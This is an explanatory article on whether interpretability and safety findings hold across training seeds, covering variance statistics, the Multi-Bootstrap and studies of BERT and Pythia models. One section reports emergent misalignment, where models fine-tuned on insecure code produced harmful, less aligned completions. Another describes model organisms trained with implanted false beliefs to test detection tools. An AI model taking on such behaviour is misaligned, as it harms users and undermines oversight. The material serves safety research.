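# Checking interpretability and safety findings across training seeds

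## What a training seed changes and how to generalise beyond one run

A neural network begins as a large set of random-looking numbers, called weights, which a program computes from a single starting number, the training seed. Training then adjusts the weights until the network does its task well. Running the same training program on the same data with a different seed produces a different network. The two networks often score about the same on an ordinary test, but they may differ in how they treat unfamiliar inputs, which internal parts perform which functions, or how often they do something harmful.

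Interpretability and safety researchers study those last differences. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's outputs by what happens inside it, and safety researchers test, among other things, whether a model misbehaves. Training is expensive, so most published work on language models relies on a few publicly released ones, as Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues noted in *The MultiBERTs* (2021). A finding from one of these models may not hold for another model trained the same way.

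A run is one complete training of a model with one seed, and a checkpoint is the model's saved weights at one point in a run. The training procedure is everything shared by runs that differ only in seed, namely the architecture, data, objective and settings.

### What the number controls

*Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (2022) describes the random steps in training an ordinary network. The random number generator sets the initial weights and the order of the examples in each pass through the data. If training uses dropout, the generator also picks a random share of the network's units to switch off, which keeps the network from relying too heavily on any of them. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error, the seed also determines which actions the model tries, as in the maze-like worlds of *Memory or a Clock?* (2026).

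Researchers can vary these ingredients one at a time. *The FID Lottery* (Dufour, Efros and Pérez, 2026) did this for image generators, using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a standard measure of how far generated images are from real ones. The standard deviation of FID across runs was 0.44 when everything varied, 0.29 when only the initial weights varied, 0.22 when only the data order varied, and 0.34 when only the random noise added at each training step varied. For a language model with 300 million parameters, *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured a spread in loss (prediction error) of 0.0082 when both weights and order varied, 0.0076 with weights alone and 0.0072 with order alone. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) had earlier found similar results for fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts an already trained model to a task.

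So the parts overlap heavily, probably because training amplifies small differences whatever their source. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) demonstrates this with image classifiers. Slightly changing a single weight at the start was enough to make two short runs disagree on 7.0 to 7.5% of their predictions, compared with about 8.5% for two runs with entirely different seeds.

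A study that varies only one source of randomness will therefore often capture most of the spread, but it should say which one it varied, because "seed" doesn't always cover the same things. The three seeds in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) changed the initial weights and dropout but not the data shuffling, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. The appendix discloses this and treats the reported spread as a lower bound. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025), "seed" covers weights and data order in one set of experiments and only weights in the others. Hugging Face's *Trainer*, a common training tool, allows either, with one setting for the seed (42 by default) and an optional second one for the data.

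Fixing the seed makes a run repeatable, at best. The documentation of a widely used training library, PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026), warns that identical seeds may give different results on different hardware or with a different release of the software. One cause is that computers round when they add, so the order of additions affects the total. When Dufour and colleagues trained 24 times with every seed fixed, the final weights still differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size, although the FID scores hardly changed. Even if repetition were perfect, running seed 42 a hundred times would produce the same model each time and give no information about models trained with other seeds.

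### Four things that papers call seeds

When a paper reports results "over five seeds", the phrase can refer to any of four experiments.

- A new pretraining seed means repeating the long first training on general data. This is the expensive one.
- A new fine-tuning seed means repeating only the shorter, later training on a particular task or behaviour, from the same pretrained model each time.
- A new tool seed means retraining the instrument and leaving the model alone. Many interpretability tools are themselves small networks. A probe is a classifier that reads some property off a model's internal activity, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites that activity as a few active features out of a large set. Sellam and colleagues, for instance, trained five classifiers on the frozen output of each of their language models.
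- A new evaluation seed changes the choice of prompts, the split of the data or the model's randomly sampled answers. It retrains nothing.

Evaluation seeds cause the most confusion, because rerunning an evaluation takes little compute and the resulting error bars look just like those from other kinds of seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) recommends at least ten seed runs on a small mathematics test. These runs all test one trained model, so the advice is sensible for measuring that model. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits the uncertainty in such a measurement into noise from the sampled answers, which repetition reduces, and noise from the choice of questions, which repetition on the same questions does not. Neither kind of noise includes the variation from training the model again.

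Repeating a cheap late stage cannot replace repeating an expensive early one, and a short formula makes the reason plain. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning*, studied methods that make a trained model forget chosen data. Suppose a researcher trains *I* models and applies the forgetting method *J* times to each. Let *T* be the variance that comes from training and *U* the variance that comes from the forgetting step. The variance of the overall average is then

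(*T* + *U*/*J*) / *I*

With one trained model, *I* is 1, so raising *J* shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves *T* unchanged. Some forgetting methods have no randomness of their own, so repeating them on one trained model gives the same result every time. For one such method, the training seed alone produced a variance of 455 in accuracy on the data to be forgotten, a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The same formula applies when a researcher fine-tunes one pretrained model ten times and wants to draw conclusions about pretraining.

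### One checkpoint or a whole procedure

How many training runs a study needs depends on what it claims. Sellam and colleagues distinguish the artifact, which is a particular trained model, from the procedure that produced it. A company that wants to know whether the model it is about to release will help with a cyberattack needs to test that one checkpoint with many good prompts. Retraining would only produce a model that the company isn't going to release. The claims "fine-tuning on insecure code makes models broadly harmful" and "networks trained on this task develop this circuit" are about procedures, so testing them requires several runs.

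One run is enough to show that a training procedure *can* produce a deceptive model, but it takes more runs to show that the procedure usually does, or to estimate how often.

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly argues that an interpretability study need not generalise in every direction at once, but that a study of whether development converges across seeds needs models trained with several seeds. The paper acknowledges that most models have only one released seed, but argues that a question can be important even if it is hard to investigate.

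Each of the two kinds of statement has its own kind of uncertainty. Sampling error comes from testing one model on a limited number of prompts or answers. Between-run spread is the standard deviation of a measurement across runs that differ only in seed. The usual error bar shows sampling error, and between-run spread can be much larger. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek and tested them on 1,000 questions, which gave a sampling error of about ±3.4 points. When they trained one configuration three times, they got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range exceeded every effect of data or training recipe they had been trying to interpret. Other measurements varied little across the three runs. All three models reasoned in Greek practically all the time (though a share at its ceiling has little room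 to vary), and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. Between-run spread can therefore differ from one measurement to another, even across the same runs.

A statistically significant result can fail in the same way. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to pick the one true statement about a picture. With their original seed, increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate on 1,000 test items by 1.0 percentage point, with an interval of 0.1 to 2.0. When they retrained at both sizes with three new seeds, the average error rate was 3.97% with the smaller set and 4.03% with the larger one.

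### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher fine-tunes a model five times, changing only the seed, and gives each model the same 1,000 prompts. The models misbehave on 5%, 15%, 25%, 35% and 45% of the prompts.

Suppose first that the researcher had trained only the last model. The standard error of its rate is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 1,000) = 0.0157. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, so the 95% interval is 45% plus or minus 3 points, which is correct as a description of that model.

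Now take all five.

- The mean is (5 + 15 + 25 + 35 + 45) / 5 = 25%.
- The distances from the mean are −20, −10, 0, 10 and 20. Their squares add up to 1,000.
- Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 250. Its square root, 15.8 points, is the between-run spread.
- The standard error of the mean is 15.8 / √5 = 7.1 points.
- With only five runs the spread itself is uncertain, so the multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution and is 2.78 instead of 1.96. The margin is 7.1 × 2.78 = 19.6 points.

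The procedure's mean rate is therefore 25%, with an interval of about 5 to 45%. Somebody who had seen only the last run and reported 45 ± 3 as a property of the procedure would have been 20 points above the five-run mean, with an error bar far too small to hint at it. More prompts would not have helped. A hundred thousand of them would shrink the ±3 to ±0.3, and the spread between runs would remain at nearly 16 points. (The 5-to-45 interval is also about the average of many runs. A single new run could easily land outside it.)

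Answers from the same run share the same weights, so the five tests do not provide 5,000 independent pieces of evidence about the training procedure. Pooling them into one test of 5,000 answers, which gives 25% plus or minus 1.2 points, treats them as if they did. *Gradient-Free Few-Shot Adaptation of Vision Models via Agentic Coding* (2026) measured how a related shortcut would have affected its results. Counting the same 120 test photos once for each of five seeds, as if they were different photos, would have made the typical interval half as wide as it should have been.

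Each run's rate is an estimate, so sampling error also inflates the apparent spread between runs. Here it accounts for less than 1% of the variance of 250. It can account for much more when the runs' rates are close together, which is why *Memory or a Clock?* tests the same weights repeatedly to estimate its share.

### The Multi-Bootstrap

The t-interval doesn't account for the choice of prompts. All five models answered the same ones, so if those prompts happened to be unusually provocative, all five rates would be too high, and comparing the runs with each other wouldn't reveal it. Sellam and colleagues designed the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for the choice of seeds and the choice of test items at once. A bootstrap estimates how far a result might have varied by repeatedly drawing new samples from the data already in hand.

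1. Score every run on every test item, which gives a table with a row for each item and a column for each run. Average each column to get the run's score, then average the runs. With *n* runs whose scores are *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the estimate is (*L*₁ + … + *L*ₙ) / *n*. It stands in for the average over all the seeds one might have used.
2. Draw *n* runs at random from the *n* available, with replacement. From runs A to E one might draw B, B, C, E and A.
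3. Separately, draw as many test items as there are in the test, again with replacement. Every drawn run gets the same drawn items.
4. Compute the estimate again on this reshuffled table.
5. Repeat, say, 1,000 times. The scatter of the new estimates around the original one approximates the original's error.

Resampling both the seeds and the items matters. In the gender-bias study that accompanied the method, one comparison had a p-value of 0.005 when only the seeds were resampled and 0.132 when the items were resampled too.

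Most studies make a comparison, and its design determines how to resample the runs and items. If researchers apply extra training to each of several pretrained models to see whether it helps, the design is paired, because every treated model has an untreated version from the same seed. Each repetition uses the same drawn runs and items for both versions and records the difference, so the variation the two versions share largely cancels. If the second group comes from separate pretraining runs, the design is unpaired. Both groups still get the same drawn items, but runs are drawn separately for each group. This assumes that the two groups' errors are uncorrelated, which is cautious unless the errors are negatively correlated. If the comparison is with a single published model, researchers can only check where its score falls in the interval for the new runs. They can't tell how much that model's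 own score would have changed with another seed.

If each of five pretrained models has five fine-tuning runs, the method draws from the five pretraining seeds and averages all the fine-tuning runs for each seed drawn. It does not treat the 25 results as independent.

The p-value for the hypothesis that a treatment brings no improvement is the fraction of repetitions in which the estimated improvement is negative. If 12 of 1,000 repetitions give a negative estimate, the p-value is 0.012.

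Sellam and colleagues prove that the method's estimate of the error distribution approaches the true distribution as the number of seeds and the number of test items both grow large. Tests usually have hundreds or thousands of items, but studies often have far fewer seeds. With three seeds, there are only ten different combinations to draw, and one draw in nine consists of the same run three times. If all three runs improved, no redrawing of runs can turn the average negative, and with a large test the p-value comes out near zero, even though a treatment that does nothing would produce three improvements out of three about one time in eight. Even with the five invented runs above, redrawing gives an interval of roughly 13 to 37%, narrower than the t-interval's 5 to 45%.

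The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect and the spread between runs, and a few runs give a poor estimate of that spread. From three runs, Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimated a between-run spread of 4.4 points, with a 95% interval of 2.3 to 27.7.

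## Repeated fine-tuning: generalisation, misalignment and explanations

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute for researchers to measure the spread between runs properly. But studies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, had used at most ten fine-tuning runs before McCoy, Min and Linzen did 100 for *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019).

### One hundred fine-tunings of BERT

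All 100 runs fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, to predict whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the training examples. On new pairs from the same collection, all the models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On average, two models gave the same label to 93.1% of these pairs.

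McCoy and colleagues then tested the models on HANS, an out-of-distribution test, meaning its examples differ in kind from the training data. HANS detects shortcuts, such as assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on word overlap will predict that it does. On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0 to 66% across the models, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would score 50%, so even the best model was far from mastering the distinction.

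Most of HANS showed no such spread. It has six main categories, and five gave fairly consistent results. In the three where the shortcut happens to give the right answer, every model scored at least 93%. In two of the three where it gives the wrong answer, nearly all the models did badly, with ranges of 1 to 14% and 3 to 24%. Only the word-overlap pairs with a false second sentence produced a wide range, 5 to 55%. A researcher with a single model could therefore have reported most of BERT's failures on HANS correctly and been badly wrong about one. (Category averages hide some detail, though. Inside the 3-to-24% category, accuracy on one sentence type, beginning with words like "Unless the senators ran", went from 14 to 70%. Inside the variable category, all 100 models failed on passive sentences, scoring 4% or less.)

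Even the narrow range of scores on the ordinary test may come more from the test than from differences between the models. If all 100 models were equally good overall but each got different borderline items wrong, their scores would still vary. With 9,815 items and disagreement on at most 6.9% of them, independent errors would give the scores a standard deviation of up to 0.19 percentage points. A hundred such scores would span roughly 0.9 points, compared with the actual span of 1.2.

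*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* estimates how much runs really differ in quality. It takes each item's error rate across runs, calculates how much the total scores would vary if the errors were independent, and subtracts that from the observed variance. In 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller version of BERT on a paraphrase task, the scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but real differences in quality had an estimated standard deviation of only 0.21 points. The best seed's lead on such a test would therefore be mostly due to luck.

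There were two exceptions. The first was the larger BERT, whose fine-tuning is notoriously unstable. Its standard deviation was 2.24 points, and its real standard deviation was 2.08. The second was testing on data that differed from the training data. Among 1,000 image classifiers, the estimated real standard deviation was 0.034 points on the standard test and 0.257 on sketches. HANS is another example of this second exception. Test noise alone could produce a standard deviation of 17 points on the swapped pairs only if there were fewer than six pairs.

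Later work found a matching difference in the weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, took pairs of these same models, with weights θ_A and θ_B, and tested mixtures of the form

αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B

for values of α between 0 and 1. This amounts to walking in a straight line from one model to the other and measuring the loss on ordinary MNLI pairs along the way. Between two models that did well on the word-overlap pairs the loss stayed low, and the same was true between two that did badly. Between a good one and a bad one it rose to a barrier. The two groups sit in separate basins of the loss landscape.

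More training doesn't necessarily move a model out of the worse basin. On a second task, recognising duplicate questions, models near the edge of that basin sometimes moved towards the better one, while those near its centre moved further in. Models near the boundary behave a little like the other group, and the two groups also differ somewhat in their ordinary scores. Models in the better basin tend to rely on a different shortcut, based on sentence structure.

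In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) took the ten best and ten worst models on the word-overlap pairs and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. The hybrids lost almost no accuracy on MNLI when the join was in the first three quarters of the network. When the join was later, hybrids of models from different groups lost considerable accuracy, while hybrids of models from the same group still lost almost none. An explanation of the early layers of one fine-tuned BERT would therefore probably hold for the other 99, but an explanation of the last few layers might hold only for models in the same basin.

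### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

Safety researchers rarely have 100 training runs to compare. Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow task. It became widely known in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code and its outputs began to include wishes to harm people. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) looked for the effect in 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, with two seeds.

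They fine-tuned each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and trained a control on secure code, because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", three times each. Another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 (fully aligned). The effect is the control's average score minus that of the model trained on insecure code, so a positive number means that the model trained on insecure code was less aligned than the control.

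| Model | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Gap between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | 1.36 |
| Qwen3-235B | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | 1.07 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | 0.66 |
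| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | +0.33 (p = 0.057) | −0.37 (p = 0.038) | 0.70 |

Two models showed a significant effect on both seeds, and three showed it on only one. The main results table counts seven other models as unaffected, but the text gives six. The appendix explains that Llama-3.1-8B has no result for seed 200, so only six models completed both tests without showing the effect.

The results for the three middle cases don't show that the seed determined whether the model became misaligned. All three models had positive effects on both seeds, and Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on seed 100, at p = 0.051. Showing that two seeds differ requires testing the gap between their effects, not just whether each effect differs from zero. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the two p-values imply standard errors of about 1.06 and 0.89. The gap of 0.95 is therefore smaller than its own standard error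 of about 1.4, so chance could easily produce it.

DeepSeek-V3.1 has the biggest gap in the table, 1.36 points, but counts as consistent. The best evidence that seeds differ comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model in the unaffected group. Its effect changed sign, and the gap of 0.70 is about 2.8 standard errors, though one such result among eleven models with two seeds is suggestive at most. With seed 200, its control was significantly *worse* than the model trained on insecure code, which is hard to explain as an effect of the code. More likely, two fine-tuned models can differ by a few tenths of a point for incidental reasons. The p-values don't account for this variation, because each compares only two particular trained models. Comparing controls trained with different seeds would show how large such differences get without insecure code.

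Two seeds are also too few to measure the spread. For DeepSeek-V3.1, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of 1.36 / √2 = 0.96 points, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 31 on a ten-point scale. Pooling all eleven pairs gives a rough standard deviation of 0.5 points, which includes sampling error. Pooling assumes that every model has the same spread, which looks doubtful when the gaps range from 0.04 to 1.36 points.

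Some of the findings still look solid. DeepSeek-V3.1's effect was large on both seeds compared with any gap in the table. The effects in the two consistent models stayed significant on both seeds after a correction for 23 tests. When Schreiber and Goldstein replaced the code with reckless medical advice, all 12 models became significantly misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein's proposed remedy, stopping training at the last checkpoint before the model scores significantly worse than its control, is more sensitive to the seed. Qwen3-235B could train until step 24 on one seed, learning 96.6% of the coding task, but only until step 12 on the other, learning 75.1%. The seeds differed more on a separate test of truthfulness. Llama-3.1-70B had to stop at step 12 on seed 100, having learned none of the task, but could continue to step 32 on seed 200 and learn 93.2% of it. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base learned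 100% of the task on one seed and 5.9% on the other. Schreiber and Goldstein describe two learning patterns, one in which a model learns the task before it becomes untruthful and one in which both happen together. Llama and DeepSeek each switched patterns between seeds. Some of this variation may come from the significance threshold, which can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in stopping time.

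### Stable results from model organisms

A model organism is a model that researchers have given a known odd behaviour to test whether their detection methods find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the seed hardly affected how easy the behaviour was to find. If the effect had been strong, a method's score on one model organism would mean little.

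Researchers trained small language models to have one of three harmless quirks, such as believing eight false facts about baking cakes, and used seven training methods for each quirk. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. For the cake quirk, they repeated all seven methods with the training data in two new orders, giving three runs per method. The detection methods' scores barely changed within almost every set of three runs. In the few exceptions, the scores varied much less between runs than between training methods.

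The rate at which the models stated the false facts was also stable. The standard deviation between data orders, pooled over the seven methods, was 2.1 percentage points, about the same as the sampling error of a single score. The least stable method had rates of 29.7%, 24.1% and 23.0%.

The training method mattered far more. One of the detection tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average over the trained models. The average was 10.8% when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's original preference training, and 16.3% when they had copied it into a different model by training that model on the first one's answers.

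This is good evidence against a large seed effect in that setting, but the setting is narrow. The researchers had the resources to repeat only the cake quirk, and their tools generally did poorly on it whatever the seed. Scores near the minimum can't fall much further, so they would look similar across seeds even if the seed mattered. A quirk that the tools usually find would make a better test.

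### Explanations and internal activity

Models that agree in their answers may still need different explanations. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) measured this in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*. For each dataset, they fine-tuned 200 copies of RoBERTa, an English relative of BERT, or of CamemBERT, a French one. They kept only models with statistically equal accuracy and only texts that all of those models labelled alike. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word's contribution to the answer. To measure stability, they correlated each model's word scores with the average scores of the others. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and random explanations would give about 0.

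When models had to distinguish sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", stability was close to perfect, and the explanations singled out the name. Loncour and colleagues then replaced "James" with random words, so that only the absence of "John" marked the second class. The models still classified every sentence correctly, but stability for that class fell to about 0.7. The explanation method can only score words that are present, and no word in those sentences indicated the class.

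Stability also differed between two realistic tasks: sorting research abstracts into astrophysics and mathematics, and sorting French press articles into news and opinion. The researchers suspect that the abstracts' more distinctive vocabulary caused the difference, though the texts also differed in length and language. A highlighted word in one model is thus fairly safe evidence when a single word settles the answer, but weaker evidence when the answer depends on something missing or on how the words relate.

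A popular alternative is to compare a model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and credit the difference to the training. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, asked how much of that difference a second run would reproduce. They used a sparse autoencoder to turn the activity of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, into features at two layers. They then listed the 10,000 strongest links between features that were active together, and defined the distance between two models as

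1 − (links on both lists) / (links on either list)

After ordinary supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the model was 0.057 to 0.061 away from the original, while two fine-tuned models that differed only in seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart. Fine-tuning replaced about 300 of the 10,000 links, and switching seeds replaced about 180. Training had a real effect here, since all the fine-tuned models were further from the original than from each other, and the same held for a larger Llama model. But many of the links that changed in one run would not change in another.

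Other kinds of training gave weaker results. After direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the distance from the original was about the same as the distance between reruns. This distance did not grow steadily with more training. As training increased, the number of runs clearly beyond the noise went from three of four to one and back to three. Chen and colleagues had first counted none, two and four, and thought the effect grew with training. They withdrew that claim after finding that they had computed some of the lists on a different type of graphics processor, which by itself shifted the distances by about as much as a new seed; the corrected counts use one type throughout. After light reinforcement learning, none of five runs stood out from the noise, although the model had got better at its task. The researchers treat this as a failure to detect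 a change, since they could have missed a change common to all the runs.

They also show that a few reruns can prove little. If fine-tuning did nothing beyond what a rerun does, the original model would behave like one more run. With *k* reruns, any of the *k* + 1 models could then be the odd one out, so the chance that it is the original would be at most 1/(*k* + 1). By this argument, four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2, however large the effect, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Chen and colleagues later made 20 reruns, and the original was the odd one out in all 20 comparisons. This result establishes only that the links changed. When they disrupted features specific to the fine-tuned model, the effects didn't show that training had given those features a new role.

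A rerun can also be inconclusive. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, studied language models that flag unusual days in employees' computer logs. The explanation for a flag lists internal features that are more active on days of misuse. To test whether these features affect the model's predictions, one removes them and compares the resulting change in predictions with the change from a control edit, which should be as similar as possible but leave the features alone. Angdembay found that a small, well-chosen change in the definition of "similar" can eliminate the difference between the two changes.

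For a detector with 3 billion parameters, that result came from one training seed, so Angdembay trained three more, and one replicated it. The other two were uninformative on the test of individual cases, because only three to nine cases had an effect large enough to measure and the rule set in advance required ten. Reporting only that one seed in three replicated the result would be accurate, but it would wrongly suggest that the other two contradicted it. On logs from real people in a staged competition, two out of two seeds replicated the result.

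## Repeated pretraining and repeated training of sparse autoencoders

The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues all started from the same pretrained BERT, so comparing them doesn't show what a second pretraining would have produced. Sellam and colleagues pretrained BERT-Base, the smaller version of BERT, 25 times with different initial weights and data orders. Each run used 16 of Google's TPU chips for about four and a half days, or roughly 1,728 TPU-hours. They released the models as the MultiBERTs so that other researchers could study pretraining seeds without repeating the runs.

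The new pretraining runs added variation beyond what fine-tuning produces. Two models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds gave the same label to 93.6% of ordinary MNLI pairs, compared with 90.1% for two models with different pretraining seeds. On the HANS pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, models agreed on 88.3% of pairs with the same pretraining seed and 81.9% with different ones.

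The original BERT, on which thousands of papers rely, was also unusual. It beat all 25 new models at recognising duplicate questions but did worse than them at finding answers in a passage. Chance may not be the only reason, because Sellam and colleagues couldn't get the exact original training data and trained their models for twice as many steps.

### Gender bias in 25 pretrained models

Their main case study was coreference, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. In a sentence about an engineer and a client, a biased system might connect "he" with the engineer and "she" with the client whatever the sentence means. The researchers trained five small classifiers for this task on top of each BERT and tested them on Winogender, a set of 720 template sentences covering 60 occupations. For each occupation, they measured how much more strongly the system associated it with one gender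 than the other. They correlated these 60 numbers with US statistics on the gender makeup of each occupation. A correlation of 0 means the system's associations don't follow the statistics, and 1 means they follow them perfectly.

Accuracy hardly varied between pretraining runs (62.6% ± 1.2 points), but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7. Measuring accuracy alone would therefore not have identified a heavily biased model.

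Some of this range comes from the classifiers, but most of it comes from pretraining. The pretrained models' average biases had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with about 0.05 if the pretraining seed had made no difference. Sellam and colleagues then trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretrained models. The average bias was 0.571 for one model and 0.368 for another (p = 0.009), but they picked the first model for this test because it stood out, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

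They also tested a remedy by randomly swapping male and female pronouns in the training text. Training each of the 25 models for another 50,000 steps on this text cut the average correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), with no significant change in accuracy. The paired design let the researchers detect this drop despite the wide range between seeds.

Sellam and colleagues also pretrained another 25 models on the swapped text from the start, which lowered the average correlation by a further 0.064. This comparison was unpaired, and the Multi-Bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.132, compared with 0.005 when only the seeds were resampled and 0.053 when only the occupations were. These p-values imply that the choice of occupations contributed roughly twice as much variance to the comparison as the choice of seeds. A longer list of occupations would therefore probably have done more than pretraining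 more models to show whether the further reduction was real, at a tiny fraction of the cost.

### PolyPythias and stable pretraining

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining for models that predict the next word, the kind chatbots are built on, whereas BERT fills in missing words. It extended Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each run took 143,000 steps over the same 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and saved 154 checkpoints.

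In these 50 runs, the seed changed both the initial weights and the composition of the training batches. The training program shuffles documents before packing them into sequences of fixed length, so each run saw different sequences, not just the same ones in a different order. The researchers also released six runs at 160 million parameters in which only the initial weights or only the data varied.

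Their main conclusion is that pretraining is largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. The researchers also trained probes to read seven linguistic properties, including parts of speech, names and sentiment, from the models' internal activity. The probes' scores changed in much the same way over the course of every run. Most measurements began to improve around step 1,000, regardless of seed or model size.

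The models agreed much less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. On two science tests, kappa between seeds settled at about 0.5. If a test has four options and the models choose each equally often, *p*ₑ is 0.25, so a kappa of 0.5 means the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. Two runs with equal accuracy would then disagree on three questions in eight. These are small models, and many of their answers are probably close to guesses, which a slight difference in weights can change.

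Measures of gender bias also varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this to small and unreliable bias tests rather than to real differences between the models. That explanation is less convincing for the MultiBERTs, where the difference between two pretrained models persisted when the occupations were resampled.

Two runs, both at 410 million parameters, were outliers, with accuracy more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. Both also had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Two failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate of about 3% to 56%, so it is unclear how often models of this size fail or whether larger models fail more often.

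The researchers used training maps to see where the outliers went wrong. They described the weights at each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as their average size and variance. A hidden Markov model, which sorts a sequence of measurements into a few underlying states, then assigned each checkpoint to one of five states. Normal runs passed through the five in order. The outliers reached the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back to an earlier state. They departed from the normal sequence well before their test scores dropped.

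At 410 million parameters, the number of checkpoints in each state explained 99% of the variance in final accuracy. But two outliers among the ten runs dominate that variance, so almost any measurement that separates them from the other eight would fit well. With ten runs and four counts that can vary freely, chance alone would explain about 44% on average. At the four smaller sizes, which had no outliers, the maps explained 75%, 64%, 41% and 3%. The maps are also of little use as an early warning, because reliable predictions required about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

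Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, looked more closely at how the runs differ. They took five seeds at each model size and compared the probabilities that the models gave to every possible next token, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities and grows as they differ. The models became more alike until about step 256, when their predictions mostly reflected how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. Prediction error fell throughout training, even while the models were diverging.

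At the end of training, the runs agreed best on frequent words and on function words such as "the". They differed more on rare words than they had before training began. A finding about how one model handles common function words is therefore probably safer to generalise than one about rare names or technical terms.

### The same attention heads in different places

Models from training runs with similar test scores may still use different parts of the network to perform the same task. An attention head is a component that sets, for each token, how much information flows to it from each earlier token. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Sean Trott studied one of the simplest kinds, the 1-back head, which attends mainly to the token immediately before the current one. Trott measured this attention at 16 points in training for Pythia models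 of four sizes, with nine seeds per size.

Strong 1-back heads emerged between about step 512 and step 2,000 in every size of model. The curves of strongest 1-back attention over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two seeds of the same size, compared with 0.95 between models of different sizes. Such high correlations are fairly easy to get when every curve starts low and rises to a plateau. The early checkpoints are also each about twice as far into training as the last, so smaller differences in timing would not show. Still, the schedule looks much the same across seeds, although the location of the heads varies. In the 14-million-parameter models, which have six layers, the strongest 1-back heads tended to appear in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others.

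In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) found the same pattern for a more demanding task. The word "lamb" means something different in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and some heads attend from the ambiguous word to the adjective that settles its meaning. They tested whether the distance between a model's two internal representations of "lamb" matched human ratings of how related the two meanings are. In all nine seeds of the smallest Pythia, performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints, and attention to the adjective changed most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most strongly to the adjective was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest.

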